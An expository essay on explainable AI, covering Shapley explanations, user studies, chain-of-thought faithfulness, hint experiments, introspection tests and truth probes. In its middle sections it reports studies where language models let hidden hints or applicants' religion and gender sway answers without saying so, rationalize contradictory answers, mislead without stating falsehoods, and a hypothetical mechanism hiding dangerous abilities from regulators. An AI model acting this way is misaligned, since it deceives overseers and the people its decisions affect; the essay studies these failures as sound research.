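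The officer makes eight more correct decisions but misses 18 of the system's 20 errors, up from 10. Someone who followed all the advice would make 80 correct decisions. Researchers should therefore report separately how people respond to correct and to wrong advice, and compare people's accuracy with that of the system alone.

Explanations may also affect people's trust for reasons unrelated to the system's accuracy. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people judged systems that answered questions about images but were limited in how they handled colour. The researchers expected explanations to expose this limitation. Instead, people who saw explanations rated all the systems' abilities higher, even though the answers were wrong. The median rating of overall competence rose from 1 to 2, which was still low.

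Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that even data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which was SHAP. Some user studies have had more encouraging results. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people who saw a system's decision rules predicted its behaviour most accurately. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explaining the whole workflow helped 17 non-experts understand a music or product recommendation system. However, it also cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, which found that user studies often disagree about trust, understanding and performance.

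### From tables to conversations

Most of these experiments used fixed tables, rules or formulas. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) rated what explanation systems offered at the time on a seven-level scale. According to Afroogh and colleagues, Hoffman's team started with 165 articles and selected 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that generated explanations. From lowest to highest, the levels are surface features, examples of success, examples of failure, the AI's reasoning, diagnoses of failure, exploration and interactive adaptation. Most systems were at the lower levels. The scale comes from cognitive theory, and the team did not test users, so the ratings show what help the systems offered but not how much people understood.

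Language models can now provide much of the interaction those systems lacked. Sara could ask one why her savings mattered, say that she was confused, and get a different answer. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that this makes the illusion of understanding more likely when people ask for advice about their lives. A language model can turn a messy problem into a story, arrange reasons in a neat chain, and choose metaphors close to the person's experience. Because it sounds fluent and confident, people may feel that the matter is settled and not check the answer elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

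Both works offer arguments but no experiments on explanations in conversation. The argument about fluency is plausible, but Chromik and colleagues' participants were overconfident after reading a coloured table, so the illusion of understanding can occur without fluent language. Conversation could also counter the illusion, because a language model can prompt Sara to predict the next decision before revealing it.

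Recent research suggests that how much people learn with AI depends on the form of help it gives. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which people who had used AI without restrictions performed worse when they later worked unaided. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that people learned more with a structured AI tutor. Buçinca and colleagues (2026) designed decision support to improve both people's decisions and their learning, but learning improved less consistently. These results support the older finding that doing well with help is poor evidence of understanding. But they concern learning a subject or a task, so they do not show whether a conversation about a model's decision leaves people overconfident about the model.

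Experts still disagreed about Shapley values in 2025. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered explanations in light of EU data protection law. One said that SHAP explanations made the model understandable, while two thought they might mislead people. Others found the plots confusing or uninformative. One participant pointed out that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since they could at least use it to see where to ask further questions.

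### When explanations fail, or succeed for the wrong reason

An unfaithful explanation can pass a test perfectly if the test uses only ordinary cases, because it may still predict the decisions in those cases. If the bank happens to refuse only renters and approve only homeowners, "refuse renters" predicts every real decision. A test therefore needs invented cases, such as a renter who scores 120.

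Such an explanation may still be useful. A broker who only wants to know which clients to send to the bank could rely on the rule "refuse renters" as long as the pattern lasted. But it would be bad advice for Sara, who might buy a home to get the loan, and an auditor would learn nothing from it about postcodes. The broker's success is evidence that the shortcut is reliable, but calling it understanding of the model would hide the risk that the shortcut stops working.

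When people fail a test after reading a faithful explanation, the problem may be the explanation, the reader or the test. We can start by asking whether a perfect reasoner could have answered from the explanation alone. As we saw, Sara can't work out from her Shapley values alone whether an income of 45 would be enough, so if she fails that question, the explanation lacked the information she needed. It may still be adequate for another purpose, such as comparing her with the average applicant.

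If the explanation does contain the answer, we can test whether the reader does better with more time, practice or a different presentation. In Chromik and colleagues' study, moderated participants spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 3.8 minutes for online participants, and the moderated group's predictions were closer to the model's. This suggests that effort helps, although the groups also differed in other ways. One came from a university mailing list and the other from a website for paid participants.

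That experiment also shows how hard it can be to tell why participants scored poorly. The model used five features with two possible values, one with three and one with four, which makes 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 possible applicants. Participants could enter an invented applicant into the interface and see the prediction, so with enough time and effort they could have tried all 384. Much of the information available to them came from this simulator, not from the Shapley values. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that participants did not learn the model in a few minutes, but weaker evidence about what people can learn from Shapley values.

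We also need to check that the test measures understanding. Researchers can give it to people who clearly understand the model, such as the developer who wrote the bank's formula, and to people who have seen no explanation. If the developer fails because the questions require fast mental arithmetic, or if people without an explanation do nearly as well as the developer, researchers can conclude little about the explanation from a poor result. If the developer passes easily and Sara does no better after reading the bank's letter than before, the letter has not improved her understanding, even if everything in it is true.

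## Are the reasons a system gives for its answers explanations of them?

Suppose a human loan officer refuses Sara a loan after hearing that she lost her job. The rumour is false, but Sara couldn't have afforded the repayments. The officer was also tired, and would have checked the rumour after a night's sleep. Sara's inability to pay would justify the refusal, although the officer didn't know about it. Philosophers call this a normative reason. The rumour is the officer's motivating reason, the consideration on which the officer acted. Tiredness was a cause of the refusal but not the officer's reason for it.

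If asked to explain the refusal, the officer would probably mention the rumour, and that would be correct. But people can be sincerely wrong about why they did something. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Psychologists use the term confabulation for making up an explanation without realising it.

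### Does a program have reasons?

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explanations of opaque models do not reveal the models' reasons. One family of theories identifies a person's reasons with states that cause or dispose the person to act. Graff finds it unclear how such states in an opaque model could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. In the other family, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why a loan officer cares whether borrowers have jobs. This presupposes a decision-maker with recognizable concerns and beliefs.

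The officer cares about jobs because the bank loses money when people don't repay. We can explain why the bank's formula gives income twice the weight of savings by describing how somebody chose the weights or what the bank hoped to achieve, but the formula itself has no concerns. Graff concludes that we should treat explanations of such models as causal. Describing a system as having reasons may lead people to expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

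One can reply that we demand far less from people. The officer's explanation leaves out almost everything that happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli accepts in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations of networks often sacrifice completeness, and even realism, to be easy to follow. If we accept such explanations from people, it seems unfair to reject them from machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may describe any system in terms of beliefs and aims if this helps us predict what it does.

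*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison with people, because people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A bank officer who has told colleagues that employment matters will find it awkward to approve the next unemployed applicant, but the bank's formula stays the same whatever reasons anyone gives for its decisions.

Graff is right about the bank's formula, since attributing beliefs and aims to it doesn't help us predict it. Dennett's approach is more useful for language models, which can answer further questions about what they are trying to do. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and we can't establish their accuracy by asking for more answers.

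### Turning scores into a story

Some researchers use language models to rewrite another model's importance scores as prose. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that this prose should be a narrative, with a beginning, a middle, an end and causal links, because people understand stories more easily than lists. In their example, a model assesses a 22-year-old woman who wants to borrow 3,632 euros. The amount has a SHAP score of +0.13, which moves the prediction towards bad credit risk. Her age has a score of −0.12, and renting, buying a car and being female have small negative scores.

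In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, then her age pulls the assessment back, and her status as a renter softens the concern further. This sequence doesn't come from the scores. Shapley values average over every order of the features, so they can't show that the model used the amount first. The narrative also doesn't explain why being 22 should make someone a better risk.

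Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how narrative a text is. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

(perplexity with sentences shuffled − original perplexity) / original perplexity

If shuffling an explanation's sentences raises its perplexity from 20 to 26, the score is the relative increase, 0.3. A list would score lower because the order of its sentences matters less. This measure can help researchers produce readable text, but a well-constructed story about the wrong features could score just as highly.

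### Two meanings of faithfulness

A language model can also write out steps of reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which are often separate from the answer that users see. Calling a chain of thought faithful can mean that it reports what influenced the answer, or that the answer depends on it.

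We can test whether a model's reasoning reports an influence by adding text to the prompt. If a sentence about Sara's religion changes the decision, the reasoning should mention religion. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, we change the reasoning. Suppose a model writes "2 × 40 + 10 = 90, which is below 100". We replace 90 with 110, delete the comparison, and let the model continue. If it now approves Sara, the decision depended on that step. If it still refuses her, it may have ignored the written calculation, or it may have corrected our mistake. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues shortened and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and inserted errors into it. It reports that the effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks.

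Reasoning can pass one test and fail the other. A sentence about religion might lead a model to write a harsher account of Sara's debts, which then leads it to refuse her. The decision depends on the written reasoning, which omits the influence of religion. This is rationalization, an argument that supports a conclusion while hiding what led to it. A model might also write reasoning that correctly reports the influence of a hint but has no effect on the answer.

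A correct explanation may not guide what a model does next. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models adjust a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, with little information about why a change made programs faster. Their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When the models tuned the settings for training another model, where they could observe more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their changes succeeded. These are only two tasks, but they show why Chacón Sartori also asks for a "basing relation", meaning that the model acts on the reason it gives.

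### Hints and hidden influences

Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the one in the hint, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One kind of hint merely reordered the options. These are the results for the other five:

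| Source of the hinted answer | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of the difference between models. An earlier comparison, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models.

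The rates depend heavily on the method. When Young used keywords and a panel of three other models instead of Claude, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues, using less explicit hints, had found 39 per cent in 2025. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to report. This matters most for the first row of the table, because that hint changed only 11 per cent of answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the professor hint, which changed 34 per cent.

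People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 responses that had been influenced by a hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4 per cent of them, both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. Young describes a similar gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A keyword search also can't distinguish "the professor is probably right" from "I will ignore the professor".

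Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted as hints. They had a language model suggest features that might sway a decision, then created pairs of applications that differed in only one of these features. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 invented loan applications. When only a sentence about religion differed, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other. Five of the seven models they tested also favoured women for loans, usually without citing gender.

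The difference of 3.7 points, or about 93 approvals out of 2,500, is strong evidence that religion affected Claude's decisions overall, but weaker evidence about any one applicant. Suppose Claude approved 193 applicants only in the minority version and 100 only in the majority version. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers took only one response to each version, so as many as 100 changes in each direction could be due to chance. In those cases, reasoning that left out religion would be accurate.

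The test can also be too lenient, because it counts a feature as disclosed whenever the system discusses it as a factor, even to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant to lending. If an applicant's background did change the decision, that statement was false, but the test still counted it as disclosure.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of rationalization without changing any facts in the prompt. They asked pairs of questions such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly from the hemispheres. But it also wrongly answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200,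 once arguing that "south of" meant little for places so far apart.

Such systematic contradictions appeared in 0.04 per cent of the 4,834 pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the lowest share, and in 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, the highest. The researchers could partly predict a bias towards yes or no from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. This supports the view that some of the arguments were rationalizations, though different wording might also make a model recall different facts.

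### How much comes from self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations help observers predict its answers in similar cases. They also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction, and other models' explanations closed 31.7 per cent. A model's own explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families of models. So models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but other models' explanations provided most of the same benefit.

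One of their examples involves a self-driving car that will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't be the whole explanation. The model answered each case separately, with no record of the principle it had cited, so it could not check its second answer against that principle as a person might.

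### Tests of introspection

In early tests, language models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly. But a model can describe itself accurately without introspection. It can correctly state who made it because its training data included that fact, and another model might recognise a hard question equally well.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. They asked, for example, what the second character of the model's response to a given prompt would be. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself, with 49.4 per cent accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6 per cent.

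A model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. That would give it special access to what it would do, but not to why. The advantage also disappeared in the test closest to the hint experiments, where both models predicted whether a user's hint or challenge would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

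Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, intervened on a model's internal states instead. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activity when it was asked about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity, told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one. To count as introspective, the model's report had to be accurate and depend on the internal state, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own previous words. Lindsey also required the model to internally represent the state as its own, but had only indirect evidence that it did.

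With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" pattern at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer depended on its internal state, but its claim that the word was intentional was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

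Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen detected the injected pattern in up to 53.9 per cent of coherent responses, depending on where it was injected, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept was. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was into later layers. They conclude that the models can detect a change without direct access to its content. A continuing injection then makes the model more likely to produce the right word.

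Some of the detections may not be introspective. With one setting, Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of coherent responses that it felt as if it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) disputes the conclusion about content, because responses and internal states can carry information about which concept researchers injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may persist even if the model cannot introspect on it. Training can improve performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not seen in training.

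Even perfect detection of injected concepts wouldn't show that a model can identify the causes of its decisions. Qwen's guesses resemble the shoppers' explanations because something real happened inside Qwen and inside the shoppers, but their accounts of it came from elsewhere. To explain why it refused an application, a model would have to report which part of the application made the difference, and the hint experiments show that models often fail to do this.

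### When a stated reason is evidence about a cause

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses Sara and cites her low income. The citation is evidence that income made the difference only if the model would be less likely to cite income when something else made the difference. Suppose it cites income in 90 per cent of refusals where income made the difference and in 80 per cent of other refusals. If we started with a 50 per cent probability that income made the difference, the citation raises it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

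A reason that a model rarely gives can be much more informative. Suppose it mentions postcode in 40 per cent of refusals where postcode made the difference and in 2 per cent of the others. Starting again from even odds, a mention raises the probability that postcode made the difference to 0.4 / 0.42, or 95 per cent. Without a mention, it falls only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.98), or 38 per cent. An auditor should therefore take a mention of postcode seriously but should not be reassured if the model doesn't mention it.

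We can learn these rates only by changing applications and observing the decisions, and a rate measured for one influence may not apply to another. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. To find out whether postcode affected Sara's chances, the bank can run her application 20 times with her own postcode and 20 times with a favoured one. If the model refuses her 19 times with her own and 4 times with the other, postcode affected her chances, even if the only reason it gave each time was her income.

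## How can philosophers and computer scientists work on these questions together?

A language model's stated reasons are often poor evidence of what influenced it, so some researchers have tried to read its beliefs directly from its internal activity. To judge whether they have succeeded, we need both experiments and an account of what would count as a belief. Computer scientists and philosophers both worked on this problem between 2022 and 2024, and the later papers responded to the earlier ones.

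### Probes for belief

A model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this a misconception next. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that the model must have some internal record of whether the sentence is true. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and animals, and recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed each one. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only this activity.

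Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about one topic. It was right 71 per cent of the time on average with one language model and 83 per cent with another. The first model was right only about 54 per cent of the time when it was given a few examples and prompted to judge the sentences itself. They described their method as extracting the model's "internal belief".

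Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a probe that doesn't need anyone to label sentences as true or false. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its loss for the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second adds a penalty of 0.25 per pair if the probe outputs 0.5 for everything. The probe's accuracy was often above 80 per cent, but it was only 62 per cent on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

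### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They describe themselves as philosophers, "not ML people", in an online summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. They posted their paper in June 2023, two months after Azaria and Mitchell posted theirs.

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann made some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then measured how often probes trained on different layers of the model were right:

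| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes did worse than guessing on the negated facts. Even after training on 550 negated sentences about companies, as well as on the original versions of the facts, they did only slightly better than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would have been wrong about nearly every negated fact whose original it got right, scoring about 17 per cent. So the probes were doing something more complicated than ignoring "not", but they weren't detecting truth.

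The probes that used pairs had very low losses, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. A probe that always assigns 1 to the first kind and 0 to the second has a loss of zero, regardless of which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and adjusted the data to prevent it, but the adjustment failed on these sentences.

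### When does a state count as a belief?

More negations in the training data would probably produce better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they would not solve the underlying problem. People can label sentences reliably only when the facts are settled. On such sentences, a probe that detects truth would score the same as one that detects whether a sentence is both true and easy to verify online, or both true and commonly believed. We would find out which property a probe detects only on disputed questions, where we most want to use it.

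Consistency doesn't identify truth. If the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed is 0.6, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.4, and these add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation do. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a machine-learning paper that cites Levinstein and Herrmann, makes a similar argument.

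Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that information counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it, a requirement they take from Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, and you make excellent forecasts by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he tells you, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model's activity that the model never uses.

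Levinstein and Herrmann also defend the possibility that language models have beliefs. Some critics had argued that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot keep track of what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these critics confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and tracking the truth helped them have more. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on prediction has also led language models to track the truth.

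### New data and interventions

Marks and Tegmark responded within months in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote simple, unambiguous statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and credited Levinstein and Herrmann with the idea of adding negations and statements joined by "and" or "or". In the two larger models they tested, a probe trained only on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

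They also considered whether probes might detect probable text instead of true statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns France a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. They therefore trained another probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. This probe did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some sets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. This is good evidence that the models represent more than how probable a sentence is.

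Finally, they intervened on the models. They showed a model a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", shifted its activity in the direction that their probe associated with truth, and asked whether the statement was true. Let D be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

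If D is normally −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and the shift raises it from −0.5 to 0.3, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones. A matching formula measures shifts in the other direction. These are some of the results for models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
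|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row shows that the models use this information when they judge statements, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show. The second row calls for caution because a direction unrelated to facts also had a large effect. Truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements used for this test. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation was −0.89, would separate the two better. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", so Levinstein and Herrmann's first argument still applies.

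### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then set out what a representation has to be like for us to call it a belief:

- accuracy: where the model should know the answer, most of the beliefs we read from it are true;
- coherence: the beliefs are logically consistent and stay the same when we reword a sentence;
- uniformity: the same way of reading them works for different subjects;
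- use: the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein treat Marks and Tegmark's interventions as evidence of use, but they want tests that go beyond asking whether a sentence is true. For example, we could shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then ask the model what to take on a walk in the rain. If it had been relying on that belief, it should now be less likely to recommend an umbrella.

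They also find weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same, so larger models may do better on this criterion.

The exchange changed the philosophy as well. Decision theorists usually work out people's beliefs from their choices. Suppose you are 70 per cent sure that a borrower will repay. I ask for your probability x, and promise to pay you 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the borrower repays and 1 − x² dollars otherwise. If you answer 0.7, you can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If you exaggerate and answer 1, you can expect only 0.70. But the payment encourages an honest answer only from someone who can receive money and wants it. Herrmann and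 Levinstein conclude that we should look for a language model's beliefs inside it, where researchers have far better access than they have to a human brain.

They also required a model's beliefs to be true, although many philosophers would prefer to require reasonable beliefs. That seems fairer, because a person deceived by bad evidence can have beliefs that are reasonable but false. But it is hard to determine which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet, whereas researchers can easily check whether a belief such as "Paris is in France" is true.

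Some of their reasons for looking inside language models have since weakened. In 2024 they wrote that these models did no long-term planning and had few ways of acting on the world. Afroogh and colleagues describe newer systems in which language models select which tools to use and in what order. These systems provide much more behaviour from which to infer beliefs.

### What each side added

The computer scientists began with a method and data but no account of what would make a probe's output a belief. The philosophers supplied an account, and they also found a confound, the missing negations, by running experiments. In 2023 they argued that a belief must be used, but they did not test whether the models used what the probes had found. Marks and Tegmark had the techniques to test this.

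Williams and colleagues present the interventions as a result of the philosophers' criticism. Marks and Tegmark credit the philosophers for the negations, but they cite earlier machine-learning research, including work by Geiger and colleagues, for the interventions. That research led to the theory of causal abstraction, which draws on philosophical and formal theories of causation. So philosophy probably contributed to the interventions indirectly, through theories of causation, rather than through the philosophers' criticism.

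### Does mechanistic interpretability need philosophers?

Williams and colleagues use this exchange, along with recent research on introspection, to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy as an ongoing partner. They also use the example of deception. Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one believes to be false, and deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, so a person can deceive without lying, for instance by leaving something out. A probe that detects false statements would miss this kind of deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports tests of three open models, some of which could reliably mislead without stating anything false.

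Even if developers could detect every case of concealment in a model, they would still have to decide which ones to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms inside a model. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from people with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. All three conceal information, but developers should remove only the first. Ethicists can help them explain why, for example by asking whether the people denied the information have a right to it.

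Williams and colleagues agree that some philosophy deserves the criticism that armchair theorising contributes nothing to an experimental field, but they point out that philosophers now replicate and design experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann are a convincing example, since their results would have mattered even to someone who rejected their account of belief.

Another objection is that researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues reply that this takes training, and that philosophers can more easily question a field's assumptions because they don't have to build the systems. This reply is only partly convincing, because noticing that a dataset lacks the word "not" takes no philosophical training, and computer scientists also criticise their field's assumptions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), for example, identifies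 three flawed assumptions behind existing probes. Training matters more for questions like what separates a belief from mere information. Philosophers have debated these for decades, and researchers who don't know the debates are likely to repeat old mistakes.

Williams and colleagues respond to the objection that philosophy has no track record by listing influential papers that cite philosophers. Citations show that researchers know about an idea, but not that it improved their work. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still cited Levinstein and Herrmann in November 2026, more than three years after their paper appeared. The negations are stronger evidence because we can say what changed. Marks and Tegmark built datasets that could expose a fault the earlier ones had hidden. This shows that philosophers can help, but to show that the field needs them,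 we would have to know how soon somebody else would have found the same problems.

### Should explanation give way to verification?

Afroogh and colleagues think post hoc explanation has problems that better definitions can't fix. They object to explanations of opaque models that are meant to win users' trust, but accept that the same tools can help developers find faults. They believe the field confuses correlation with causation, and one level of explanation with another. For example, a method may describe a calculation while its users think it describes the system's reasoning.

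Their main argument concerns an opaque model M₁ and a second model M₂ that is supposed to explain it.

1. If M₂ is complete and faithful, then M₁ is no longer opaque and didn't need a second model.
2. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, then its relation to M₁ is opaque, and we need a third model M₃ to explain that relation.
3. The same choice applies to M₃, so we either reach a complete explanation, which makes the whole arrangement unnecessary, or go on adding models forever.

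This goes further than Rudin's argument that a perfect surrogate could replace the original. Afroogh and colleagues compare their argument to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. That set contains itself if and only if it doesn't. In Afroogh and colleagues' argument, neither case implies the other, so it is a dilemma rather than a paradox, and we can question both halves.

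In the first case, the explanation has succeeded. Suppose researchers discover that a network they could not understand adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock. They can now replace the network with a line of arithmetic, but they needed the explanation to learn that. The term "self-elimination" makes this sound like a failure only because Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as applying to models that remain opaque.

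The second case depends on the assumption that we can learn only from another model how an incomplete explanation relates to the original. Often we can state the relation and test it ourselves. For the lender that prefers middle incomes, the explanation "between incomes of 35 and 45, each extra thousand adds three to five points" is incomplete but true, and we can check it by running the lender's model. An incomplete explanation can also be enough for some purposes. Longo and colleagues mention a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. A map that highlights the watermark shows very little of the network's calculation, but it gives developers a good reason to distrust the classifier.

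This reply works only if someone knows where the explanation stops being accurate. Users often don't, and Afroogh and colleagues have a stronger case here. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias, though this doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy. In another study they cite, people trusted genuine explanations about as much as ones that contained no useful information.

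Afroogh and colleagues compare expert certification of AI systems to the testing of medicines. People have taken acetaminophen safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. For a system that recommends treatments, good trials should count for more than a plausible explanation. But testers have to decide what to test. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model that appeared to detect sepsis but was responding to patterns in a hospital's workflow. The model might well have passed tests at the same hospital, but testers who knew what it relied on would have known to try it somewhere else.

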